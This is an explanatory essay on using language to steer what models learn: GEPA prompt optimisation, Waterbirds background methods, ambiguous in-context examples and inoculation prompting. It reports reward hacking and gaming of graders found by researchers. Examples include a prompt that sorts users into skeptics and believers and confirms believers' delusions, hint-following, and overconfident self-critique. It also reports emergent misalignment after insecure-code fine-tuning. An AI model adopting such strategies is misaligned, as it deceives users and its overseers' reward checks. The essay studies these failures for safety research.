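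They used an existing method called GEPA. An executor model attempts many training examples under some initial instructions, and a reward function scores each attempt. An optimiser model then receives the examples, attempts and scores, and proposes better instructions. The process repeats and keeps the instructions with the highest reward. Reward again takes the place of the likelihood, and the only prior is what the optimiser tends to write, starting from the initial instructions.

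In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that language often gives a model much more to learn from than reinforcement learning does. A transcript of a failed attempt can show what went wrong, while a reward is only a number. *Object Aligner* (2026), which uses GEPA to improve prompts for structured data, says that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning.

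Biddulph and Carroll built three environments with exploitable rewards:

- In Hinted MMLU, a model answers multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint when there is one and answering correctly otherwise.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users describe mistaken or speculative ideas. Notes on past conversations show that some of them trust AI advice uncritically while others check it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users only.
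- In Word Chain, a model links words through common phrases, as in "rock", "roll", "dice", and then criticises its own chain. Another model grades the result and may reject a link if the criticism mentions a flaw, so it pays to be overconfident.

In these cases, the exploit scores higher than honest behaviour, so they are not ties like the one between the two husky rules. A human prior would have to outweigh the evidence, as with the ink marks around skin lesions.

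GEPA found the exploits and usually described them in plain English. One of its prompts for Targeted Sycophancy instructed the executor to search the notes for signs of trust, then sort users into skeptics and believers. The executor was to reject a skeptic's idea, citing psychology or stress, and confirm a believer's idea, mentioning things like covert surveillance or quantum mechanics. Anybody who read this prompt would see the problem. When models were trained on the same reward with reinforcement learning, their written reasoning sometimes expressed disbelief in the user's idea, but it very rarely mentioned that the answer depended on how trusting the user was.

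In a wider comparison of prompts and trained models that exploited the reward about equally often, Biddulph and Carroll checked whether each prompt described the exploit and whether each model's reasoning mentioned it. A large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described it, while the trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently in all three environments. But the researchers expected the prompts to have an advantage, because they had chosen environments in which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it in writing. They think hacking in coding tasks is easier to detect from a model's reasoning because it usually takes planning. The comparison is also uneven because a prompt has to contain a single strategy that covers every case, while a model's reasoning concerns only the question at hand.

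Training can make a model's reasoning more likely to disclose exploits learned through reinforcement learning. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a separate experiment in which models learned to follow misleading cues in questions. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning of a model first trained to disclose when a cue influenced it mentioned the exploit 94 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a model without that training. Better training of the reasoning could therefore reduce the advantage of prompts, although someone would still have to read the reasoning case by case, whereas a prompt can be reviewed once, before anyone uses the model.

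### Applying the human prior after the search

A readable prompt can also be edited. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete only the instructions that described the exploit. This generally lowered the reward used in training, raised a separate measure of what the researchers wanted, and made hacking less frequent. The prompts had therefore contained useful advice as well as the exploit, and at least some of the benefit remained after the deletion.

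One edit shortened a Targeted Sycophancy prompt by removing the step that sorted users and all the advice about believers. It left instructions to point out the lack of scientific evidence, with references to psychology and stress, and to give professional-sounding advice. The executor would then treat every user as it had previously treated skeptics.

Deleting a line amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero after the search has finished. Imitative generalisation would apply the prior during the search, which can find a better prompt without the exploit. Suppose the best prompt scores 90 points and contains an exploit, and the best prompt without an exploit scores 80. Removing the exploit from the first prompt might leave one that scores only 70, because the search shaped its other instructions to work with the exploit. Searching again from the edited prompt could find the 80-point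 prompt, but with the same flawed reward it could also find the exploit again.

Editing afterwards, however, has the practical advantage that the editor has only one prompt to read, while a search with a human prior may need thousands of judgements about candidate texts, many of them strange. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could do this editing carefully. In their experiments a language model did it, so the results depend on that model's estimate of what people would find objectionable.

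The text can also help developers repair the reward. Developers who read a prompt telling the model to follow hints learn that the training questions contain hints, which they can then remove. In Word Chain, they could hide the model's self-criticism from the grader. The prompts for Targeted Sycophancy often told the executor to direct skeptical users to mental health professionals, which matched a criterion in the reward function that favoured suggesting these users talk to a human. Such repairs would make later training safer, whether that training changed weights or instructions.

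### What the instructions leave out

The prompts performed worse than reinforcement learning in two of the three environments. Biddulph and Carroll suggest this may be because some strategies are hard to put into words, much as Polanyi said of recognising a face. The search method may also be a cause, since it makes a few large changes where reinforcement learning makes many small ones. They partly closed the gap by giving the optimiser sample answers from a model that had learned the task through reinforcement learning. This helped even when they withheld that model's reasoning, so the optimiser could infer some of the strategy from the answers alone.

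The remaining gap is a problem for anyone who uses a prompt to find out what a trained model has learned, because the prompt may describe only the part that is easy to express. A reader of *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* suggested comparing the internal activity of the trained and prompted models to get some idea of what the prompt is missing. Another check would be to repeat the search with different random seeds and see whether the resulting prompts are consistent.

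The optimiser can also make a prompt worse. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports that when GEPA started from a defective prompt for school mathematics problems, it reduced accuracy from 23.81 to 13.50 per cent. The paper attributes this to GEPA not recording what each rewrite is meant to fix. The paper's own method states a hypothesis about what is wrong before rewriting the prompt, then tests the change. It reached 87.57 per cent from the same starting prompt. A reader of GEPA's final prompt may not be able to tell why each instruction is there.

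A prompt also contains only what the search had to add to the executor's existing behaviour. In an early version of Word Chain, the executor often wrote no self-criticism, even though the task instructions called for it to be ruthless. It was already avoiding the grader's objections, so the search did not need to add the exploit to the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll had to change the task to require as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. A prompt can therefore look harmless even if the executor had bad habits from the start.

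### Whether people can vet what is written

Editing sometimes reduced hacking without eliminating it, because the editing model did not recognise that a phrase it left in encouraged hacking. In Hinted MMLU, the hint could be a fake program that seemed to grade the model's answer. After the editing model deleted the explicit instruction to exploit such hints, a remaining sentence that described the executor as a logic engine interacting with a grading script still made it copy the fake program's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, a leftover instruction to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the executor endorse users' beliefs.

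A careful person might have caught these phrases, since both look odd in context. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which the problem was harder to spot. One model had to find defects and explain its findings, and another judged the explanations. A change to the prompt made the first model use the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. An instruction to use standard terms looks like ordinary style advice, and only a separate measurement showed that the model's precision in identifying defects had not changed.

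Wahi also describes an incident in which corrupted labels led the optimisation to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. A reviewer who reads only the final prompt could easily miss the deletion. Such mistakes are still easier to trace in text than in weights, since developers can compare versions and restore an old one. But limiting how many words an optimiser may change does not limit how far the model's behaviour changes because, as Wahi points out, a single line can have a large effect and a long addition hardly any.

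The underlying difficulty is that an interpreter's own prior affects how it uses a sentence. Suppose a search that is building a guide to recognising huskies adds the sentence "Huskies are Arctic dogs." The sentence is true and a reviewer would approve it, but an interpreter that associates "Arctic" with snow might now use the background of the picture. If the addition raises the probability of the right label from 0.90 to 0.98 on each of 200 photographs taken on snow, it improves the fit by about 17 nats, so the search will probably keep it. The interpreter might then miss a husky on grass that a person with the same guide would recognise.

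People can therefore only partly vet learning that is stored as text. They can find a strategy that the text states openly, such as flattering trusting users, more easily than they could find it in weights. But the interpreter may not understand each sentence as they do. Ellis's system reduces this problem by turning every sentence into a program that people can inspect and run, but nobody can write such a program for "looks like a wolf".

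For less exact sentences, developers could compare the interpreter's answers with those of people using the same text, as imitative generalisation requires for its likelihood model. With the husky guide, a few unlabelled photographs taken on grass would reveal the difference. GEPA has no such check because it scores instructions only by reward, so an instruction can score highest even if a person would follow it differently.

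## Using words to steer image classifiers away from backgrounds

A phrase like "looks like a wolf" is often too vague to separate similar breeds, so most image classifiers store what they learn as weights. People can still use a sentence during training to influence which rule the weights compute. The standard test for such methods is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird does, much as snow predicts the label in pictures of huskies.

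### The Waterbirds test

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. A classifier must label each picture as a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), seabirds and waterfowl, such as puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds bamboo and broadleaf forests.

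In the original training set, 95 per cent of each class appears on the matching background. In a harder version, all of them do.

| Group | Original training set | Complete correlation | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3,694 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,101 | 642 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95 per cent of the original training pictures right. On the test set it would get 50 per cent right overall but misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, which would be zero for this classifier.

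The 240 exceptions in the original set are strong evidence against the background rule. Suppose a rule based on the bird gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, while a rule based on the background gives 0.95 to labels that match the background and 0.05 to the others. The bird rule's log-likelihood is then about 900 nats higher. A network may still learn the background and memorise the exceptions, as Shah and colleagues' networks seem to have done. When the background matches the label in every training image, both rules can fit equally well, so the problem is underspecified.

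Many remedies for spurious correlations depend on exceptions to the correlation, so they fail when there are none. Deep Feature Reweighting, for example, retrains a network's last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report that its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.7 to 15.1 per cent when they removed the exceptions from the training data, compared with a fall from 74.9 to 33.4 per cent for ordinary training.

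### From a sentence to a map of pixels

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, supply the missing information with two short phrases, "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". Neither phrase mentions backgrounds or explains how the two classes differ. Their method, GALS, works in three steps:

1. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with captions from the web, turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers. The better the phrase fits the picture, the more similar the lists are.
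2. A technique called Grad-CAM estimates how much each part of the picture contributes to that similarity. This gives a coarse map of 7 by 7 squares, which the researchers average over the two phrases, enlarge to the size of the picture and rescale to run from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (relevant).
3. A ResNet-50 trains on the labelled pictures as usual, but with an added penalty for relying on pixels that the map marks as irrelevant.

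The quantity that training minimises is

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ |∂y/∂x| × (1 − A), summed over all pixels and averaged over pictures

Here ∂y/∂x is how sensitive the classifier's output y is to a small change in pixel x, A is the map's value at that pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose A is 0.9 on a duck's wing and 0.1 on the lake behind it. The same sensitivity then adds nine times as much to the penalty on the lake as on the wing. If a rule based on the bird and one based on the background predict the labels equally well, the penalty will usually favour the bird rule. The penalty acts as a prior, as weight decay does, but people can set it by naming an object.

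Petryk and colleagues use CLIP only to make the maps, because it is poor at telling landbirds from waterbirds. "Landbird" and "waterbird" are rare in captions, whereas "bird" is common. CLIP therefore only has to find the bird, and the ResNet learns the distinction from the labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy. ABN is a network that learns its own attention map without language.

| Method | 95% correlation | Complete correlation |
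|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Simple classifier trained on CLIP's features | 56.9 | 32.2 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 73.1 | 34.3 |
| ABN | 65.0 | 41.6 |
| GALS | 76.5 | 56.7 |

The phrases added about 3 points when the data contained exceptions and 22 points when it contained none, as one would expect of a prior. But GALS was still weak on its worst group, since guessing would score 50 per cent. Petryk and colleagues also located the spot in each picture that mattered most to each trained classifier. Under complete correlation, that spot was on the bird in 46 per cent of pictures after ordinary training and 59 per cent with GALS.

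### The same pictures with different words

If words can choose between hypotheses, different words should lead to a different choice. Petryk and colleagues tested this by keeping the completely correlated training set and changing the task to recognising the background. They replaced "bird" with "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape". The new phrases raised worst-group accuracy on backgrounds from 72.9 per cent with ordinary training to 80.2 per cent. The same labelled pictures therefore produced a better classifier of either birds or backgrounds, depending on the phrases used.

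The researchers chose settings such as λ by measuring accuracy on a labelled validation set, in which half of each class has the unusual background. Those labels distinguish the two rules, so the researchers had some information beyond D and the words. Someone with only D and a sentence would have to choose λ in another way.

The phrases can also help when nobody has identified the misleading feature. Petryk and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish five red-meat dishes using photographs of cluttered plates, some of them wrongly labelled. Phrases such as "a photo of meat" raised its accuracy from 67.4 to 71.2 per cent. In another experiment, a classifier predicted whether people had described someone in a photograph as a man, a woman or just a person. The phrase "a photo of a person" and its variant narrowed the gap in accuracy between women and men, raising it on women from 66.8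 to 74.2 per cent but lowering it on men from 83.6 to 79.8.

GALS fails when CLIP's map is wrong. In some pictures, the map missed the bird or the meat, and the classifier kept using distracting parts of the picture. Petryk and colleagues warn that CLIP may also work poorly with more complicated descriptions, such as "the person in the blue shirt sitting next to the table". If CLIP marked the table as well as the person, training would push the classifier towards using both.

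### Changing the instruction instead of the weights

Some models answer written questions about pictures, so a person can try to change which features they use without retraining them. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested this on the conflict pictures that Geirhos and colleagues made. With a neutral prompt to choose which of 16 labels best described the picture, the models' shape bias ranged from about 53 to 74 per cent, far above an ordinary ResNet-50's but well below people's.

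The researchers then tried instructions such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." They also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the measured accuracy and shape bias as feedback. Prompts alone could lower shape bias to 49 per cent or raise it to 72 per cent without significantly changing accuracy.

Steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape, so the models remained far from human behaviour. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the part of the model that processes the picture keeps information about both cues, and the language part tends to suppress one of them. A prompt may therefore influence which cue survives, but it can't recover information that the picture-processing part has already lost. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues show conflict pictures in which outlines appear in what should be pure texture,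 so some "texture" answers may be responses to shape.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that when a printed word conflicts with the colour of its ink, models overwhelmingly follow the word. The researchers could reliably flip a model's preference by shifting its internal representation towards a word, but shifting it towards a colour worked less well. These models were easier to steer towards the cue they already preferred, whereas the models Gavrikov and colleagues studied mostly preferred shape but were easier to steer towards texture. The two groups used different steering methods, so it is hard to say in advance which instructions a model will follow well.

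Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model that reasons in text before answering, to ignore the background in Waterbirds images. With no training on Waterbirds, the model reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.6 per cent. They report that it did significantly worse without the instruction, which suggests that the background had been affecting its answers.

A large version of CLIP, given only the class names, scored 31.5 per cent on the same test. This is even lower than the smaller CLIP model's result in the GALS experiments, although the prompts may have differed, so a larger model alone evidently does not solve the problem. But the same large model did well on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in settings such as snow and jungle, with a worst-group accuracy between 80 and 92 per cent, depending on the version of the test. Roder and Schweighofer attribute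 this to the many dog pictures in its training data and to the lack of a strong link between these breeds and particular backgrounds. Waterbirds, by contrast, do live near water, so a model that learns from ordinary pictures and captions is likely to pick up the correlation that the test is meant to expose.

### Describing the classes or removing the background

Describing the classes seems to help less than telling the network where to look. One method in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* uses a language model to measure how similar the class descriptions are, then trains an image classifier so that its internal representations of pictures have matching similarities. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on waterbirds over land only from 12.5 to 18.2 per cent. A second method, which passes each picture's representation through a frozen part of a language model, reached 20.2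 per cent.

The first method's gain may have been small because its target similarity for any two pictures depends only on their labels. If every waterbird in D were on water, a network that recognised only water could match all the targets exactly. The descriptions would add knowledge about the classes but wouldn't show which part of a picture the labels refer to. GALS does show this, because its map is different for each picture.

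Another approach is to find the background inside the network's representation and remove it. Suppose z is the list of numbers that represents a picture, and v is a direction of length 1 along which pictures change from land to water. Then

z′ = z − (z · v) v

removes whatever z contains along that direction. People can estimate v by comparing pictures with different backgrounds. With a model like CLIP, they can also use words, for example by subtracting the representation of "a photo of a forest" from that of "a photo of a lake".

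It is hard to make sure that v represents the concept it is named after. In preliminary experiments for *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of steering, randomly chosen pictures produced directions that represented the bird rather than the background. Removing such a direction would damage the feature that people want to keep. *SwordBench* avoided this by comparing birds of the same class on different backgrounds, such as landbirds on land and landbirds on water. A completely correlated training set contains no such pairs. Computing v from two sentences would avoid the need for them, but if CLIP has mostly seen the word "lake" with pictures of ducks, removing "lake" may also remove part of "duck".

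### Two classifiers and a few labels

Diversify and Disambiguate, the two-output method of Lee and colleagues, uses no words, but it needs new, unlabelled pictures in which the correlation no longer holds. The loss has three parts:

loss = prediction error of both outputs on D + λ₁ × I + λ₂ × R

The second part, I, is the mutual information between the two outputs' answers on the new pictures, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

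I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) p(b))], summed over all pairs of answers a and b

Suppose there are 400 new pictures, 100 from each group. If both outputs follow the background, they always agree, and I is ln 2, or about 0.69. If they always disagree, I is also 0.69, because each answer still determines the other. If one follows the bird and the other follows the background, all four pairs of answers are equally common and I is zero. Training therefore rewards the two outputs for using different features, but not for simply contradicting each other.

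An output could also make I zero by predicting "landbird" for every new picture. The third part of the loss, R, discourages this by penalising an output whose mix of predictions differs from an expected mix, such as the proportions in D.

After training, a person labels a few of the new pictures on which the two outputs disagree most, to decide which output to keep. With two classes, exactly one output is right about each of these pictures, so a single label can be enough. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in their main experiments.

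With a complete correlation, worst-group accuracy was 7.0 per cent after ordinary training and 82.4 per cent with the method. Training two ordinary networks and using labels to choose the better one reached only 36.0 per cent, presumably because both networks had learned similar rules. The method also improved worst-group accuracy on text, from 22.8 to 71.5 per cent in a version of MultiNLI where negative words such as "never" always accompanied contradictions.

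These results depend on how birds and backgrounds are paired in the new pictures. Lee and colleagues took the pictures from the Waterbirds validation set, where the bird and the background are almost exactly independent. If 95 per cent of the new pictures had the usual pairing, and the two classes were equally common, an output that followed the bird perfectly and one that followed the background perfectly would have a mutual information of about 0.49. The loss would then push the outputs away from the two rules that people want to compare.

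There may also be more than two rules to find. Teney and colleagues object that methods with two models would miss some of the useful features in their own test, in which each picture is a collage of four images that all predict the label. Lee and colleagues tried four outputs on these collages and tested each of the four images separately. The best output for each image got 99 per cent right on the easiest, 75 and 66 per cent on the next two, and 53 per cent on the hardest, where guessing would give 50.

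A person can sometimes choose between the outputs without labelling anything. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which shows the parts of a picture that an output relies on, to Shah and colleagues' pictures of a digit above a vehicle. One output relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the task is about vehicles can choose the right output from a single training picture, even though both outputs give the same answer. In principle, a program could make the same choice by checking which output's map best matches CLIP's map for the phrase "a photo of a vehicle".

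### Where the benchmark stands

Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, gets the highest scores in their comparison by creating pictures that D lacks. It trains a small network to separate birds from backgrounds, uses another network to fill in the gaps that the birds leave, and pastes each bird onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The classifier then trains on waterbirds in forests and landbirds at sea.

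AutoBackSwap builds a human prior into the training data. Each new picture keeps the label of its bird because people believe that the label depends on the bird. If the task were to recognise backgrounds, the same pictures would need the opposite labels. When the training set included the exceptions, AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy was more than two percentage points above the next best method's 90.7 per cent. Without the exceptions, AutoBackSwap scored about 92 per cent, 13.1 points above the next best method.

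The table compares results under complete correlation. The scores for ordinary training differ greatly between studies, so each method's gain over its own baseline is more informative than its final score.

| Method | What it uses besides D | Ordinary training, % | With the method, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GALS (Petryk and colleagues) | Two phrases and CLIP | 34.3 | 56.7 |
| Diversify and Disambiguate (Lee and colleagues) | Unlabelled pictures and 16 labels | 7.0 | 82.4 |
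| AutoBackSwap (Roder and Schweighofer) | 287 pictures with the bird roughly marked | 33.4 | 92 |

By this measure, the background problem in Waterbirds is nearly solved for anyone who knows that the background is irrelevant. However, Waterbirds suits AutoBackSwap unusually well, because its makers cut out birds and pasted them onto backgrounds, and AutoBackSwap does the same with different pairings. Roder and Schweighofer warn that AutoBackSwap does not deal with misleading features in the object itself or with a preference for texture.

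Words can also replace most of the manual marking. For Waterbirds, one person spent a little over four hours marking the birds in 287 pictures. For a new set of generated pictures of four types of vehicle in four settings, Roder and Schweighofer instead gave the object's name to SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a user names. They trained the small network on its outlines for 400 pictures. Worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5 per cent with ordinary training to 87.2 per cent. As in GALS, the word only has to identify the object, and the classifier learns from the labels to tell one type from another. But the newer approach uses the word to make examples on which the rules disagree, which seems to work much better than a penalty on pixels.

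### What someone has to be able to name

A phrase takes almost no effort to write, applies to any number of pictures and requires no new labels. GALS needs only the name of the right feature, which people usually know because the task is about it. An instruction to ignore the background, or a direction that removes it, requires someone to have noticed the wrong feature. Diversify and Disambiguate doesn't require anyone to name either feature in advance, but it needs someone who can recognise the right answer when the two outputs disagree.

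This difference can be smaller than it seems. Lee and colleagues also tested their method on chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around a lung. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, a thin tube used to treat the condition, and a classifier could learn to detect the tube instead. For patients without a drain, the method raised the classifier's score from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. To get this modest gain, the researchers chose unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain and half did not, which required knowing about the drains before training started.

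A phrase such as "an X-ray of a lung" might not have helped either. Petryk and colleagues say that GALS works only when the relevant and irrelevant features occupy different pixels. Their example is judging age from a photograph when age is correlated with race in the training data, since the same face shows both. A chest drain can likewise lie across the lung, so a map of the lung would include the drain.

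## Instructions given alongside ambiguous examples

A language model can learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, but the examples may fit more than one task. If every text labelled 1 praises a film and every text labelled 0 complains about a restaurant, the labels might separate praise from complaint, or films from restaurants. A person can add an instruction to specify which distinction is meant, but the model may already tend to use the other one.

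### Examples in a prompt

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for such preferences. OpenAI trained davinci only to predict text, but trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions as well. Each prompt contained 16 examples whose labels fit two features equally well. One was the feature that people normally use the data set for, such as sentiment or whether one sentence implies another. The other was a distractor, such as topic, length or final punctuation. The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 texts for which the two features gave different labels.

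Without an instruction, davinci and text-davinci-002 both strongly preferred sentiment to the distractors. When the task involved pairs of texts, davinci tended to follow distractors such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 preferred the usual feature. Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models in four ways: adding an instruction, using meaningful label words (such as "positive" instead of 1), putting a short explanation after each example, and replacing half of the examples with ones that only the intended feature fitted. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models followed the intended feature.

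| Change to the prompt | Usual feature intended: davinci | Usual feature intended: text-davinci-002 | Distractor intended: davinci | Distractor intended: text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Meaningful labels | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Explanations | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Half the examples replaced | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

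(The columns for the usual feature leave out sentiment, which the models already followed.)

Instructions made little difference to davinci, but they helped text-davinci-002 slightly more than replacing eight of the ambiguous examples with unambiguous ones did. Eight unambiguous examples should have been overwhelming evidence, even allowing for some wrong labels. But when these examples supported a distractor, text-davinci-002 followed it only about half the time, so it used the evidence poorly.

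The effect of an instruction also depended on the feature. On MultiNLI, an instruction to classify texts by their source, government document or fiction, raised the share of answers consistent with that feature from 29 to 71 per cent. An instruction to use word overlap lowered the share consistent with overlap from 39 to 35 per cent. Si and colleagues conclude that features unrelated to meaning are hard to select by any of these methods.

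Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave people and models the same ambiguous prompts. A sentence such as "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, and either could determine whether the label was X or Y. Each prompt included one example of each label, but these didn't show which category mattered. People and many models scored about 50 per cent when the instruction didn't name the category. When it did, people were perfect on all but one of the six tasks, and only the two largest models trained with human feedback came close.

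People scored 100 per cent on the negation task even when they weren't told the category, which suggests that "not" stands out to them as a likely basis for a rule. Tamkin and colleagues also found that a language model became much better at unfamiliar ambiguous tasks after fine-tuning on a few ambiguous prompts that showed the intended generalisation. Fine-tuning on unambiguous prompts did not have this effect.

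The models in both studies date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but some newer vision-language models are also hard to steer against a preference.

### What a bad example teaches

Fine-tuning examples can be ambiguous in a more dangerous way. Suppose a user asks for help with a program in every example, and the assistant supplies insecure code without a warning. The examples fit both the rule "do this task badly" and the rule "be a bad assistant".

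*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 partly learn the second rule from such data. After fine-tuning on insecure code, these models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and others discovered this in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They also built a control data set with the same insecure answers, in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests, so changing only the users' requests changed what the models learned from the same answers.

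### Asking for the trait you don't want

In October 2025, two groups turned this observation into a general method, called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it mainly on GPT-4.1, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, mainly used smaller open models. The method has four steps:

1. The trainer identifies an unwanted trait in the training answers.
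2. The trainer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for this trait, and leaves the answers as they are.
3. The model trains on the changed data in the usual way.
4. People use the trained model without the instruction.

Unlike prompt optimisation, this method changes the weights, and the trainer throws the instruction away.

Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment used school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 wrote capitalised Spanish even in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction to write in capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The same training answers therefore produced different habits, depending on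 which habit the instruction named.

The two traits can also occur in separate answers. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on them in the ordinary way used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and French about 40 per cent. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

### Why asking for a trait can prevent it

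The logic resembles what statisticians call explaining away. If the grass is wet, it has probably rained, but rain becomes less probable once you learn that a sprinkler was on. A Spanish answer likewise has two possible causes, a habit of speaking Spanish and an instruction to do so.

The assistant in the training data might speak Spanish by default, or only when asked. In an example with invented numbers, the model's initial odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis, and the first hypothesis gives each Spanish answer a probability of 0.99 whatever the prompt. The table shows the odds after ten Spanish answers.

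| Instruction in the training prompts | Probability of a Spanish answer if the assistant speaks Spanish only when asked | Odds after ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, or an unrelated one | 0.01 | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 1 for the default habit |
| A vague one, which works half the time | 0.50 | About even |
| A clear one, which nearly always works | 0.98 | About 900 to 1 against the default habit |

If the clear instruction worked 99 per cent of the time, both hypotheses would fit every answer equally well, and the odds would stay at 1,000 to 1. Inoculation prompting thus makes the data ambiguous on purpose. With the instruction, answers that would otherwise be strong evidence for the unwanted habit are little or no evidence either way, so which hypothesis the model favours depends on its earlier training.

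The table also shows a weakness, because even at 0.98 each answer slightly favours the default habit, and after 1,000 answers the odds are about 26 to 1 in its favour. In two of their experiments, Wichers and colleagues saw signs that inoculation works less well over longer training, but they suspect a different cause, which is that training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction.

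Gradient descent's updates follow a similar pattern, though it does not calculate these odds. If a model gives the right output a probability p, an ordinary training step pushes the log-odds of that output up in proportion to 1 − p. An instruction that raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.01 to 0.98 therefore reduces this factor from 0.99 to 0.02. Tan and colleagues describe the same mechanism, in which an expected trait creates less pressure to change the model's general behaviour.

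### Controls with other instructions

A fixed instruction used only in training might work regardless of its content, because the model could link everything it learned to the instruction's presence. Tan and colleagues tested this with models trained on insecure code. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, as did a longer one saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error. A placebo with almost the same wording as the longer one, but no mention of errors, did not have this effect, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

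The researchers also trained a small Qwen model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. Giving "You are Bob" alongside these answers suppressed Spanish about as well as directly asking for Spanish did, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. An instruction can therefore work through what the model has learned to associate with it, though not always equally well.

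Wichers and colleagues' unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones too. In each of their four experiments, the training answers taught a useful skill together with something unwanted:

- A model learned to program from solutions that passed one visible test and failed on other inputs.
- A model learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which a mention of ambiance always went with a high score.
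- A model learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which it praised the user's proposed solution, which was always right.
- A model learned to write persuasive replies from Reddit comments that were also abusive.

In the programming experiment, models trained with two of the four inoculating instructions solved more problems correctly than the model had before training, although every solution they trained on was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the models still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions. One of the controls was an instruction not to write code in C#.

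The restaurant experiment is closest to the husky example. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and other reviews scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this link. With the instruction "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews", the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost to the spurious correlation. It did much worse with instructions that named food or shoe size instead. Unlike GALS, this method requires naming the wrong feature.

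Before training, trainers can compare instructions by measuring how strongly each one brings out the unwanted trait in the model. The correlation between this strength and how well the instruction later worked was 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for abusive replies, and 0.57 for both mathematics and programming with Mixtral, one of the models tested. The check failed for a base version of Qwen 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions and did not cheat when asked.

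Small changes in wording can still matter. For the mathematics problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with wrong solutions much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did. Instructions to praise the user made the model praise less, but it still agreed with mistakes, because the instructions explained the praise in the answers but not the agreement.

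### Wanted traits can disappear too

Wichers and colleagues offer a simple formula for what happens to any trait during inoculated training:

level after = level before + k × (level in the training answers − level the instruction brings out)

The levels before and after training are for ordinary prompts. The last term is the untrained model's behavior when given the instruction, and k is the share of the learned change that remains when the instruction is removed.

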